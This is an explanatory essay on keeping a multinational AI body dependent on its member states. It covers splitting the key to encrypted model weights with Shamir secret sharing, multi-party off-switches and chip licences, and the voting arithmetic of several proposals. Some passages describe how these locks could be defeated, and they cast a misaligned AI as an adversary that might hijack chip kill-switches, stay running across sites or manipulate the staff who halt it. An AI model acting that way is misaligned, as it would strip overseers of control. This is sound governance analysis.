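# Splitting control of AI model weights and computing power among states to keep a joint AI body dependent on them

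## What a joint AI body needs and what its members could hold back

A joint AI body is an organisation set up by several states to develop or run frontier AI systems, meaning those about as capable as any in existence. People who propose one usually borrow from an older institution. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) takes as its model Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

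Unusually, the plan from Forethought, a research organisation, would give each founding state part of the encrypted model and give all their leaders access to switches that shut down the data centres. The body could not carry on without these states. The plan is rough, and Forethought does not intend to pursue it further, but the idea of keeping a joint body dependent on its members can be judged separately. Whether it could work depends first on what an AI developer physically needs.

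### Weights and chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that set these strengths are called the model's weights. An algorithm sets them during training. The network produces an output, the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting weights contain what the model has learned and are stored as a file.

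The weights of a large AI model can fit on an ordinary two-terabyte hard drive. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format, or about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes.

Making such a file takes far more computing hardware than using it. The main stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, means calculating an answer to a question while the weights stay fixed. Sastry and colleagues thought that a single copy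 might need only a few dozen chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for the much larger Kimi K3, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. Serving the public takes many more chips, because a popular model runs in many copies at once. Amazon's cloud business estimated some years ago that inference made up 90 per cent of its machine-learning work.

States that can withhold computing power therefore have a strong hold over a joint body's next big training run and over any service with millions of users. Their hold over one running copy is much weaker, since 64 chips fit in a room and somebody could hide them. But according to the safety report, recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after the main training stage and from letting them calculate for longer on each question. So a body that already has good weights can improve on them with less computing power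 than it took to make them.

Weights are also harder to take back than chips. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, knew of at least one leak, and perhaps a second, after which the developer could not recall a leading model; the models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, notes that developers cannot recall these either and that users can remove the safeguards with further training. When Willison wrote about Kimi K3 on 27 July, seven providers were already selling access to it. Those copies would keep running even if Moonshot, its developer, changed its mind about the release. It evidently had not by November, when it released the successor's weights too (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only enough chips to run inference and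 a knowledge of the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

Chips, unlike weights, are ordinary physical goods. Whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if only by unplugging it, and an owner who discovers an intruder can remove them. Sastry and colleagues call this property excludability and contrast it with the "copy problem" of data and algorithms. One consequence for the members of a joint body is that they can cut off chips even after something has gone wrong, but they have to guard weights from the day training ends because a leak can't be undone.

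Know-how is the one thing the body needs that its members cannot hold back. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes how the techniques behind a good model are spread across source code, documents, messages and the memories of staff, and how some of them can be passed on in a brief conversation. Whatever else the members withhold, the body will probably still know how to train another model.

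### Keys, signatures and weights in use

Encryption uses a secret number, called a key, to turn a file into apparent noise. Anyone with the key can reverse the process. Without it, an attacker facing a sound cipher has little choice but to guess, and a common key length, 256 bits, allows about 10<sup>77</sup> possibilities. This makes it practical for states to hold a model in common, because they need to guard a 32-byte key instead of 1.56 terabytes. A technique called secret sharing lets them divide the key so that no single state can decrypt the model. The protection assumes that no unencrypted copy survives from training and that nobody kept the whole key, and someone has to check both.

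A digital signature proves who approved a message but does not hide it. The signer has two matching numbers, one private and one public, and uses the private number and the message to calculate a short code. Anyone can check the code against the public number, and the check fails if a single letter of the message has changed. Governments could use signatures to give permission. Sastry and colleagues sketch chips that would start a job only after every party had signed it. They compare this to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, which need more than one authorised person to unlock them. In 2024 they called this whole family of ideas highly speculative.

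Much of the difficulty with locking up a model comes from having to decrypt its weights to run it. Encryption protects weights well in storage, but an ordinary chip can only multiply numbers it can read. Someone must therefore supply the key before the model can run, and from then on the machine holds the unencrypted weights in memory. Members who hold shares of the key can refuse to unlock the weights. If they change their minds after unlocking them, they can't stop the running copy by withholding their shares. The shares matter again only if the machines restart and nobody has saved the weights elsewhere.

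Security engineers treat the two conditions separately. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence*, summarising RAND's recommendations, lists storage apart from security "during transport and use". RAND sees some grounds for hope about weights in use. Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights freely, so an organisation can put them behind an interface that returns answers and resists copying, and several terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice than a short document. But the organisation has to want to prevent copying, and in a joint body the people who run the interface may be the ones the members are worried about. More ambitious methods would let chips calculate on weights that stay encrypted, or hide the weights from the chips' own operators.

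### Why members would want the body to need them

International organisations already depend on their members, chiefly for money. *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations* (2021) quotes the legal scholar Amerasinghe as saying that without adequate funds they could not carry out their purposes. In 2025 the United States announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization and withholding funds meant for the UN Human Rights Council, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Balancing Act* (2025) took this as a reason to ask how autonomous such organisations are. Nobody had to design this dependence, because it follows from members paying for the budget.

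An organisation with very capable AI might outgrow its dependence on member states. It could fund itself by selling the AI's services and use the AI in place of staff whom those states might recall. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and rosehadshar, 2026) considers an extreme case involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The paper argues that whoever governs the first project to build AGI decides, by default, what the AI is trained to do. If the AI then speeds up AI research enough, the project pulls far ahead of everyone else. It might automate almost the entire economy, build an army quickly or disarm other powers without a fight, and so become an unelected world government.

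MacAskill and rosehadshar call this speculative, and it needs progress that is fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one place. They say it also depends on how far the project can get without relying on third parties, which outsiders can affect. Dependence by design limits how far the body can get alone, because the members deliberately keep control of something it cannot do without. It then still needs their consent after it no longer needs their money.

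What should they keep? Sociology has a useful rule of thumb. In Emerson's theory of power, as the lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power* set it out, one actor's dependence on another is directly proportional to how much it wants what the other controls, and inversely proportional to how available that thing is elsewhere:

dependence of the body on its members ∝ (how much it wants what they control) ÷ (how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere)

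Withholding money gives members little leverage over a joint AI body, at least if the body has something valuable to sell, because it can replace their contributions with revenue. Proposals therefore focus on members' control over the key to the model weights, the computing power and the permission to use it.

Even a small state can hold a share of the key to the model weights, because it needs only a secure office and some trustworthy officials, not its own data centre. If enough members withhold their shares, the joint body cannot decrypt the weights. Withholding a share has little effect once the weights have been decrypted.

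Compute gives more direct control, but only to states that host data centres or can switch them off remotely. Cutting a data centre's power interrupts any training run and immediately stops any running model, along with all the harmless work being done there.

Under recurring permission, chips periodically need a new licence signed by the members. In the version that Sastry and colleagues describe, a chip stops working or slows down once its licence expires. A state can therefore refuse by not signing, wherever the chips are, without sending soldiers or even a command.

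Sastry and colleagues point out that a veto over large computing jobs spreads power in one sense but concentrates it in another, because each holder gains enormous power to block jobs, including useful ones. If any member could halt the joint body's work over an unrelated dispute, such as one about fishing, the body would soon lose both its lead and its members.

### Three adversaries

Forethought's plan is mainly a defence against one member, the United States. Half of the body's compute would be there, and the stated fear is that the US government would take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. A host state that seizes a project has police, courts and soldiers, holds the chips, and can give its best engineers time to take them apart. It would not control the data centres in other countries or the other members' shares of the key unless it obtained them by pressure or theft.

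The body's own managers pose a different kind of threat. MacAskill and rosehadshar worry that the chief executive of a private AI company could outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it once the company has AGI. The director of an international body could treat member governments the same way. Managers have no army, but they have passwords, daily access to the weights in use, and control over much of what the members hear about the project.

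The AI itself may also pursue goals its makers did not intend. It has no legal authority and no soldiers, but it runs inside the computers that the locks are supposed to control, and it can talk to the people who look after them. Sastry and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI might take over a mechanism for disabling chips remotely and use it against other people's computers.

A safeguard that works against a host government may not work against the joint body's managers or the AI itself. If data centres are spread over several countries, a government that seizes the sites on its own soil gets only those sites. But the spread does little to restrain the managers, who already run all the sites, unless a host government steps in. An AI with copies running at every site may be harder still to stop, because the hosts would have to act at almost the same time. Encrypting the stored weights protects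 well against someone who steals the disks, but it does nothing to restrain a model that is already running, and a model has to be running before it can do any harm on its own account.

RAND assessed the threat from outside thieves by sorting attackers into five grades of resources and skill, then asking experts how feasible each method of attack would be for each grade. A joint body needs to assess its adversaries in the same way, but it must also account for their position, because a mid-ranking administrator inside the data centre may manage an attack that a well-funded foreign agency cannot. Adversaries may also work together. A host government that wants to take over the project, for example, would find it much easier with the director's help.

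### Substitution, compromise and disuse

A joint body can escape its dependence by substitution, getting equivalent weights or compute elsewhere without breaking any of the members' locks. It might train a new model with the know-how it still has, download an openly released one, or rent chips outside the members' control. In Emerson's terms, the body depends less on its members because it has more alternatives to them. Whether a substitute counts as equivalent depends on its use, since a somewhat weaker model may be good enough for some purposes and useless for others.

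Compromise means defeating a lock. The body, or whoever has captured it, could copy the weights out of a chip's memory, steal enough shares to rebuild the key, forge a signature, or alter a chip so that it no longer checks its licence. Stealing a share from the official who guards it counts as compromise, but persuading that official's government to use the share does not, because the lock then works as designed.

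That is a case of disuse, in which the locks work but the states do not refuse when they should. They may not know that anything is wrong. Sastry and colleagues observe that holders of a veto must learn enough about a training run to judge it, and that some of this information is commercially or personally sensitive. States may also know and hesitate, because they depend on the body too. A government whose hospitals and tax office rely on the body's models cannot cut off the body's chips without also cutting off its own services.

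## The proposals and the arithmetic of their voting rules

Whether states refuse in time depends partly on how many must refuse. Forethought proposes a specific rule, under which six of nine founding states must agree before anyone can unlock the weights. Other proposals describe shared control more briefly, and most would give every party a veto.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", would have nine founding countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips, which gives them bargaining power. Taiwan is also essential to that supply, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

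Votes would follow equity, except that companies would get none. The US would buy 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have agreed not to train their own frontier models, and other states and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting the AI's basic aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that if other countries have real influence over only a few decisions, the US is more likely to accept the arrangement and procedure is less likely to stall the project.

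The body would hire one or more companies to develop the AI; Forethought mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would need its approval for their own training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, so they would also come to depend on the body.

Half of the computing power would be outside the US, in other founding states, and the leaders of all nine founding states would have access to the off-switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights only "if technically feasible", and nobody could decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

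Forethought intends both devices to guard against defection by the US, not against the body's own managers or the AI, though they might help there too. The hired company is an obvious gap, because its staff would have the unencrypted weights when training ended, before the founders held shares of anything. All three companies that Forethought mentions are American or have an American owner, so a US government that wanted the weights could go to the company first.

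The author thinks the specifics of this work in progress are almost certainly wrong, and concedes in the footnotes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that the US might well not accept the switches. In a milder variant, each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own chips if it thought others were breaking the agreement. The author has also become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend.

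The plain-English draft treaty that follows the plan is weaker. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but no longer the consent of two-thirds of the founders, and it doesn't mention the switches or the encrypted weights. These omissions may be an oversight, but without the founders' consent rule, the US might be able to make every major decision by itself. Forethought puts the US share of the votes at 52 per cent, which is right only if states own all the equity. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and the body counted only equity that carries a vote, the US would have 52 of 78 votes, which is exactly two-thirds.

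The treaty would also be temporary. Members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began under a temporary agreement. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US started with 60.1 per cent of the votes in 1964 and accepted a cap of 40 per cent in the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. But a successful AGI project might enable the US to ignore the other members, which Intelsat's satellites did not, and the US could have that power for up to five years before a permanent treaty was negotiated.

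### Votes, vetoes and approval by all

The idea of sharing control over AI is older than Forethought's plan. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two imaginary institutes, Alpha and Beta, each worried about the risks the other might take with a new technology. They agree to give each other some control over how they use their AI. The bargain involves only the two developers, with no joint body for them to restrain.

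Sastry and colleagues apply the idea to large training runs. They would divide the "start switch" among several parties, who would use digital votes and vetoes to decide how much computing power a developer may use and for what. The parties might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The chips they sketch wait for every party's signature, so each party has a veto. Sastry and colleagues do not say how many votes would be needed in a version that did not require everyone's approval, or what the chips should do when a party fails to answer. They suggest that a developer might limit the secrets voters have to see by proving certain claims about a planned run with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

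*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) includes a similar rule in a proposed trade agreement on chips. Participating states would sell the most advanced chips only to countries with adequate AI safety rules, and the chips would begin a frontier training run only once all parties had approved it. Belfield calls this "akin to distributing a veto" and values it partly as a defence against smuggling, since a stolen chip is worth little if the parties won't approve its use. Belfield does not specify who the parties are, so an agreement with thirty members could mean thirty vetoes.

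Belfield also proposes a joint project to build frontier AI, but its members would not have this veto. The US would lead, its allies and the big AI companies would share the cost, and the computing clusters would be in the US. The paper considers consensus, one vote per state and votes weighted by contribution, and finds that each risks either gridlock or the US being outvoted. Belfield therefore expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Allies who disliked a decision could object or leave, taking their money, researchers and perhaps chip-making equipment with them. This would give them much the same leverage as members of any international organisation, except that chip-making equipment is harder to replace than money.

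The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, sets out a treaty in its *Summary* that relies on inspectors. The treaty would ban training runs above one size limit. Runs between that limit and a lower one would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This is a threshold of two out of two, so either country could block a run. The inspectors need no special chips, but a refusal stops a run only as long as the people running the data centre respect it.

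*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) relies even more on obedience. It concerns a project run by the US government alone, and its seven safety features do not include shared custody of the weights. Control rests with a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would empower to forbid a training run or the internal use of a model. Unlike a key, such a board can judge a safety argument, but a director determined to ignore the board would not need anything from it to proceed.

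In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) graded the readiness of twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale. Multi-party control of training runs, in which chips would wait for approval from several governments, received the lowest grade, "speculative", which Ansari reserves for concepts with no clear route to implementation. No prototype exists. Ansari lists unanswered questions about how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, how long to wait for one that does not respond, and how much delay the approvals would add.

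Most of those questions are about running an institution, so better cryptography would not settle them. Ansari rates chips that need a licence from a single authority at least one grade higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives medium feasibility to having one verifier approve each job and estimates that it would take two to five years, but warns that the verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. A large part of the unsolved problem therefore seems to be adding more signatories.

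Off-switches are at a similar stage. Ansari reports that people have suggested requiring several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone can disable chips remotely, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. The low grade does not apply to Forethought's other mechanism, dividing the key to a stored file, which needs no new chips and is much easier than making a data centre's operation depend on nine signatures.

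### Six of nine

If any *t* of *n* key-holders can unlock the weights, the smallest group that can prevent it has *n* − *t* + 1 members. With nine founders and a threshold of six, four founders can block the unlocking, because only five remain. If three or fewer refuse, lose their shares or fail to respond, the others can still unlock the model.

The US needs five other founders to reach the six required to decrypt the weights. It has no special standing in the division of the key, although it owns more than half of the body. There are 84 different groups of exactly six founders, and the US belongs to 56 of them, the same number as New Zealand. The other 28 groups could decrypt the weights over American objections if they had a copy of the encrypted file. The data centres on their own territory would presumably hold one.

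The US has a legal veto over major decisions because they require two-thirds of the votes and everyone else together has at most 48 per cent of the equity. It has no technical veto over decrypting the weights. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent evenly, six of them could decrypt the weights with about 11 per cent of the votes, but they would have no right to deploy the model.

Conversely, the US and five partners would have enough shares to unlock the weights but only about 61 per cent of the votes, so they would need more votes before they could lawfully deploy the model. Without votes from outside the founding group, the US would need all eight other founders, which would give it 67 per cent, enough to pass.

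Making the American share compulsory, so that unlocking took the US plus any five others, would close part of the gap. It would still prevent the US from unlocking the weights alone, as Forethought wants. But if the US seized the American data centres and left the project, the other eight could never again decrypt the weights they had helped to pay for. Without the compulsory share, any six of them could carry on at their own sites. That seems a good reason to accept the gap, though Forethought does not discuss it.

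A conflict over enforcement would be harder to tolerate. The draft treaty counts enforcing the body's agreements as a major decision, which the US can veto. If the US broke the agreement, it could therefore prevent the body from lawfully responding. The other founders could still withhold their shares, because refusing to act requires no vote. But to use the off-switches, they would probably have to act without the body's authority while accusing the US of breaking the rules.

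These counts wrongly treat all nine states as interchangeable. Suppose the US wanted to unlock the weights for its own purposes and the other Five Eyes countries went along, giving it five shares. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block it only if all four refused, because a sixth share would unlock the weights. Belfield points out that the East Asian allies rely on the US for their defence against China. In a crisis, the US might therefore need only to pressure South Korea, even though the threshold appears to require it to win over five foreign governments.

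### Abuse and deadlock

Each additional signature required to use a divided key makes it harder for the wrong people to gain access and abuse it, but also makes deadlock more likely, which can keep the right people out.

To put numbers on this, suppose that an attacker has the same chance *p* of compromising each of nine offices, and that success at one tells you nothing about the others. The probability that six or more fall is

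P = Σ C(9, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>9−*k*</sup>, added up for *k* = 6, 7, 8 and 9,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* offices out of nine. If *p* is 0.1, the term for exactly six offices is 84 × 0.1<sup>6</sup> × 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.000061. The other terms add very little, and the total is roughly 6 in 100,000. If *p* is 0.5, each of the 512 possible patterns of success and failure is equally likely, and in 130 of them at least six offices fall. That is about 25 per cent. So dividing the key turns nine fairly secure offices into a very secure system, but does much less for nine poor ones.

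The same calculation gives the chance of deadlock. The table assumes that each office has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of failing to approve a request it should approve. Nobody has measured either figure, and they only illustrate how the two risks change with the voting rule.

| Approvals needed, out of nine | Refusals that block | Chance that enough offices are compromised | Chance that a proper request fails |
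|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 1,100 | 0.09% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 in 330,000 | 5% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 in 12 million | 23% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 in 1 billion | 61% |

A threshold of six approvals looks reasonable on these assumptions. Requiring all nine, as Sastry et al. and Belfield sketch, would make abuse almost impossible but would also block about three in five proper requests. Unanimity blocks fewer proper requests when there are fewer parties. With two approvers, as in MIRI's treaty, 19 per cent of proper requests would fail, and an attacker would compromise both offices 1 per cent of the time.

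Intelsat's voting rules included a way to break deadlocks. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. But if a dispute over certain matters, including the budget, contracts and launches, had lasted 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, as Forethought notes in its history of the organisation, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

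This would be difficult to build into a divided key, because the number of shares required would still be six on the sixty-first day. Some person or machine would have to keep a spare share and release it when the time was up. Anyone planning to abuse the key would then have one more place to steal a share from, and a motive to let negotiations drag on.

The probabilities in the table are almost certainly too optimistic, because they assume that the offices fail independently. Nine governments might buy the same secure device, run the same software and hire the same installer. Suppose that each office still has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, but that a tenth of this risk comes from a flaw that all nine share. The chance that an attacker gets at least six shares rises from 6 in 100,000 to just over 1 per cent, more than 150 times as high. Requiring all nine approvals would hardly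 lower it, since the shared flaw exposes every office at once. Buying devices from different makers would help more.

Uncertainty about the attacker has a similar effect. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker is strong, with a 50 per cent chance of breaking into each office, and a 90 per cent chance that it is weaker, with about a 5.6 per cent chance against each, the average risk per office is still 10 per cent. But the chance of losing six or more is now about 2.5 per cent, nearly all of it from the case of a strong attacker. This matters for a body that builds AI, because nobody will know exactly how good its next model is at breaking into offices until they have trained it.

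Political pressure can also make several states give way together. If the other Five Eyes countries follow the US, and each of the remaining four countries has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving way, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one of the four does.

Stolen shares also pile up. If each office has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised in any year and nobody notices, after five years each has a 41 per cent chance of having been compromised, and the chance that at least six have been is 11 per cent. The founders would need to replace their shares regularly and make sure the old ones no longer worked.

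### Starting and stopping

The founders' shares give them no control over a model that is already loaded into memory. To control it, they would need either the power to stop it or a rule requiring the body to ask their permission again.

Forethought does not say whether one leader could use the switches to shut down everything or whether several would have to agree. Suppose there are nine leaders, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of trying to stop the machines for a bad reason. The chance of a shutdown for bad reasons is 61 per cent if any one leader can stop them, but 0.8 per cent if four must agree. Requiring four to agree also makes it more likely that the machines keep running when the danger is real. If each leader then has only an even chance of acting, the chance that the machines keep running is 1 in 512 when one leader is enough and about 1 in 4 when four must agree.

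The voting rule also determines how many of the nine governments an attacker must compromise. To keep a dangerous model running, an attacker must deceive, bribe or disable all nine under the "any one" rule, but only six under the "four must agree" rule. An attacker who wants to sabotage the project must control one government under the "any one" rule and four under the "four must agree" rule.

Among nine governments, a rule that four must agree to stop a model gives the same result as a rule that six must agree to continue it, provided every government answers. If four want the model to continue, three want to stop it and two cannot be reached, the model stops under the rule requiring six approvals but keeps running under the rule requiring four votes to stop. Governments are most likely to be out of reach during a war, a cyberattack or a coup, so how the rule counts silence could easily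 decide the outcome. Silence counts as refusal when chips need a fresh licence at regular intervals, and as consent when they have an ordinary off-switch.

Several designs make stopping easier than starting. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical scheme for governing AI agents already in use, requires the margin of support for starting to be at least as large as the margin for halting. Hastings-Woodhouse goes further and would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and the project would keep that colleague away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and resuming would take a supermajority of the board.

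Hastings-Woodhouse admits that staff who want the project to fail could use this to sabotage it, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause. For most purposes, though, pausing a model unnecessarily for an hour does much less damage than letting it do serious harm for an hour.

Founding states could adopt something similar by combining Forethought's two devices. Any one state could switch the machines off, which would clear the unencrypted weights from memory, and restarting would take six shares of the key. One state could interrupt the work, but to prolong the interruption it would need three others to withhold their shares too, and a government with a grievance about fishing would probably not get that support. This works only if nobody has saved an unencrypted copy of the weights. The members would also have to limit how often one state could use its switch,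 because otherwise that state could switch the machines off again after every restart.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres air-gapped, or cut off from outside networks, and accepts that this rules out a remote shutdown device. Even the US president would have to give the order through someone inside the project. Forethought also wants very strong security, but it wants eight foreign leaders to be able to shut down sites in the US. A cable for a remote switch would give hackers a way in. Without one, a leader such as the prime minister of New Zealand would have to rely on someone inside an American building to carry out the order, and American police could reach the building before that happened.

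## Splitting the key to stored weights among states

A founding state can withhold its share of the key by leaving it in a safe at home, without a cable or a helper inside an American building. If three other founders do the same, the stored weights stay locked.

### Why split the key and not the file

Instead of encrypting the weights, the founders could cut the file into nine pieces. Each founder could then read its own ninth of the model. Eight founders together would lack only a ninth of the weights and might be able to replace them with further training. Losing a single piece would also leave everyone without the complete model.

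Encrypting the file and cutting the key into nine pieces would not be much better. Each piece of a 256-bit key would be about 28 bits long, so eight founders who combined their pieces would have to guess only the last 28 bits. An ordinary computer could try all of the few hundred million possibilities in minutes.

States could in principle split control of the stored weights with padlocks. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. Every group of five must face at least one lock that none of them can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Nine founding states with a threshold of six would need 126 locks, and each state would hold 56 keys.

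Shamir's method uses arithmetic instead of padlocks. It divides a secret number into shares so that any group of a chosen size can recover the secret, while a group with one fewer share learns nothing about it. Each share is about as long as the secret. For a file the size of Kimi K3, six founders would have to combine more than nine terabytes of shares for each unlocking. It therefore makes more sense to encrypt the file and split only the key, although the weights are then only as safe as the cipher.

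### Shamir's method

In the simplest case of Shamir's method, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one holder can't do it alone because any number of lines pass through a single point.

Suppose that the secret is 7 and that any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a slope at random, say 5. All the sums are modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after division by 11 counts:

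f(*x*) = 7 + 5*x* (mod 11)

Holder 1's share is 1, the remainder from f(1) = 12. Holder 2's share is 6, from f(2) = 17, and holder 3's is 0, from f(3) = 22.

Holders 1 and 2 have the values 1 and 6, so the line rises by 5 per step. One step back from holder 1, it is at 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Holders 2 and 3 have the values 6 and 0, a change of −6, which is also 5 modulo 11. Two steps back from holder 2, the line is at 6 − 10 = −4, which is again 7. Holders 1 and 3 have the values 1 and 0, a change of −1, or 10 modulo 11, over two steps. That is 5 per step, so they also get 7.

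On its own, Holder 1 knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 1 modulo 11. The secret could be 0 if the slope is 1, 2 if the slope is 10, and so on for all eleven possible values. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven are equally likely. The dealer must allow a slope of zero, since otherwise each holder could rule out its own share as the secret.

For a threshold of *t*, the dealer uses a curve instead of a line:

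q(*x*) = *s* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>*x*<sup>*t*−1</sup> (mod *p*)

Here *s* is the secret, *p* is a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders, and the dealer picks each *a* at random from 0 to *p* − 1. Holder 1 gets q(1), holder 2 gets q(2), and so on. Because q is a polynomial of degree *t* − 1, any *t* points determine it. With only *t* − 1 points, exactly one such polynomial fits each candidate secret, so the points don't narrow down the secret. Requiring six of nine founders to combine their shares would take a polynomial of degree five.

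An attacker with five of the nine shares therefore knows no more about the key than one with none. A faster computer doesn't help, because five shares contain no information from which to calculate the key. This guarantee covers only the splitting, so an attacker who has the encrypted file can still attack the cipher, which, like many codes, is secure only because breaking it would take computers too long.

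### From the formula to a working system

Shamir's basic scheme relies on every holder being honest. In the example, holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second: 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. If holder 2 submits 5 instead of 6, the result is 8. Holder 1 then has the wrong secret, but holder 2 knows that the lie raised the result by one and can subtract one to get 7.

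In 1985 the cryptographers Benny Chor, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Baruch Awerbuch introduced secret sharing with shares that holders can check. One method works modulo 23, because the powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps. The dealer publishes the remainders of 2<sup>7</sup> and 2<sup>5</sup> after division by 23, which are 13 and 9. Anyone can then test holder 2's share by raising 2 to that share and checking that the remainder matches that of 13 × 9<sup>2</sup>, which is 18. The true share gives 2<sup>6</sup> = 64, which also leaves 18, while the false one gives 2<sup>5</sup>, which leaves 9. With numbers this small, anybody could find the 7 by trial and error. Real systems use enormous numbers, but the secrecy of the key then depends on how much computing power an attacker has, and a large quantum computer could break this version.

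A dealer who picks the secret also knows it. The founders can avoid using a dealer through distributed key generation, in which each founder picks a random line and sends every founder one point on it. Each founder then adds up the points it has received. Suppose the three holders pick 2 + 3*x*, 9 + *x* and 7 + *x*. The sum is 18 + 5*x*, which is 7 + 5*x* modulo 11. Holder 1 receives 5, 10 and 8, which add up to 23, or 1 modulo 11. All three holders end up with the same shares as before, but none of them has ever known the secret, 7.

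The founders can also use a key without putting it together. Shamir imagined a company whose executives carry magnetic cards. Any three cards would let a machine build a temporary copy of the company's secret key, sign a cheque and destroy the copy. Newer designs never make such a copy. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) defines a threshold scheme as a joint calculation that carries out a cryptographic algorithm without combining the secret key in any one place.

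For stored weights, this would take two layers of encryption. The body would encrypt each version of the model with a fresh file key, then encrypt the file key with a public key belonging to all the founders. The matching private key would exist only as shares. In the example, the private key is 7 and the public key is 13, the remainder when 2<sup>7</sup> is divided by 23. To hide a file key, the body picks a random number, say 3, publishes 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 and scrambles the file key with the remainder of 13<sup>3</sup>, which is 12. Holder 1 raises 8 to the power of its share, 1, and sends back 8. Holder 2, whose share is 6, sends back the remainder of 8<sup>6</sup>, which is 13. Dividing the square of Holder 1's reply by Holder 2's reply gives 12, since 12 × 13 and 8<sup>2</sup> both leave 18. The body can then unscramble the file key with the 12, without anyone having calculated the private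 key. Because each version has its own file key, approval to open one doesn't help the body open the next.

Shares also have to change over time. Shamir suggests drawing a new random curve through the same secret. If the slope changes from 5 to 8, the shares become 4, 1 and 9. A thief who combined holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one would calculate 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which is not the secret. If each of the nine offices has a 10 per cent annual risk of undetected theft, the chance of losing six shares that work together is 11 per cent over five years. Refreshing the shares every year and destroying the old ones cuts that to about 0.03 per cent.

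Refreshing the shares also helps when a member leaves. Shamir notes that a share counts as deleted only when even its holder cannot recover it, and a state that quits in anger is unlikely to prove it has deleted its share. The other eight can refresh their shares without the departing state, which makes its old share useless unless five of them have kept their old shares too. The threshold is then six of eight, so three refusals, rather than four, are enough to block use of the key.

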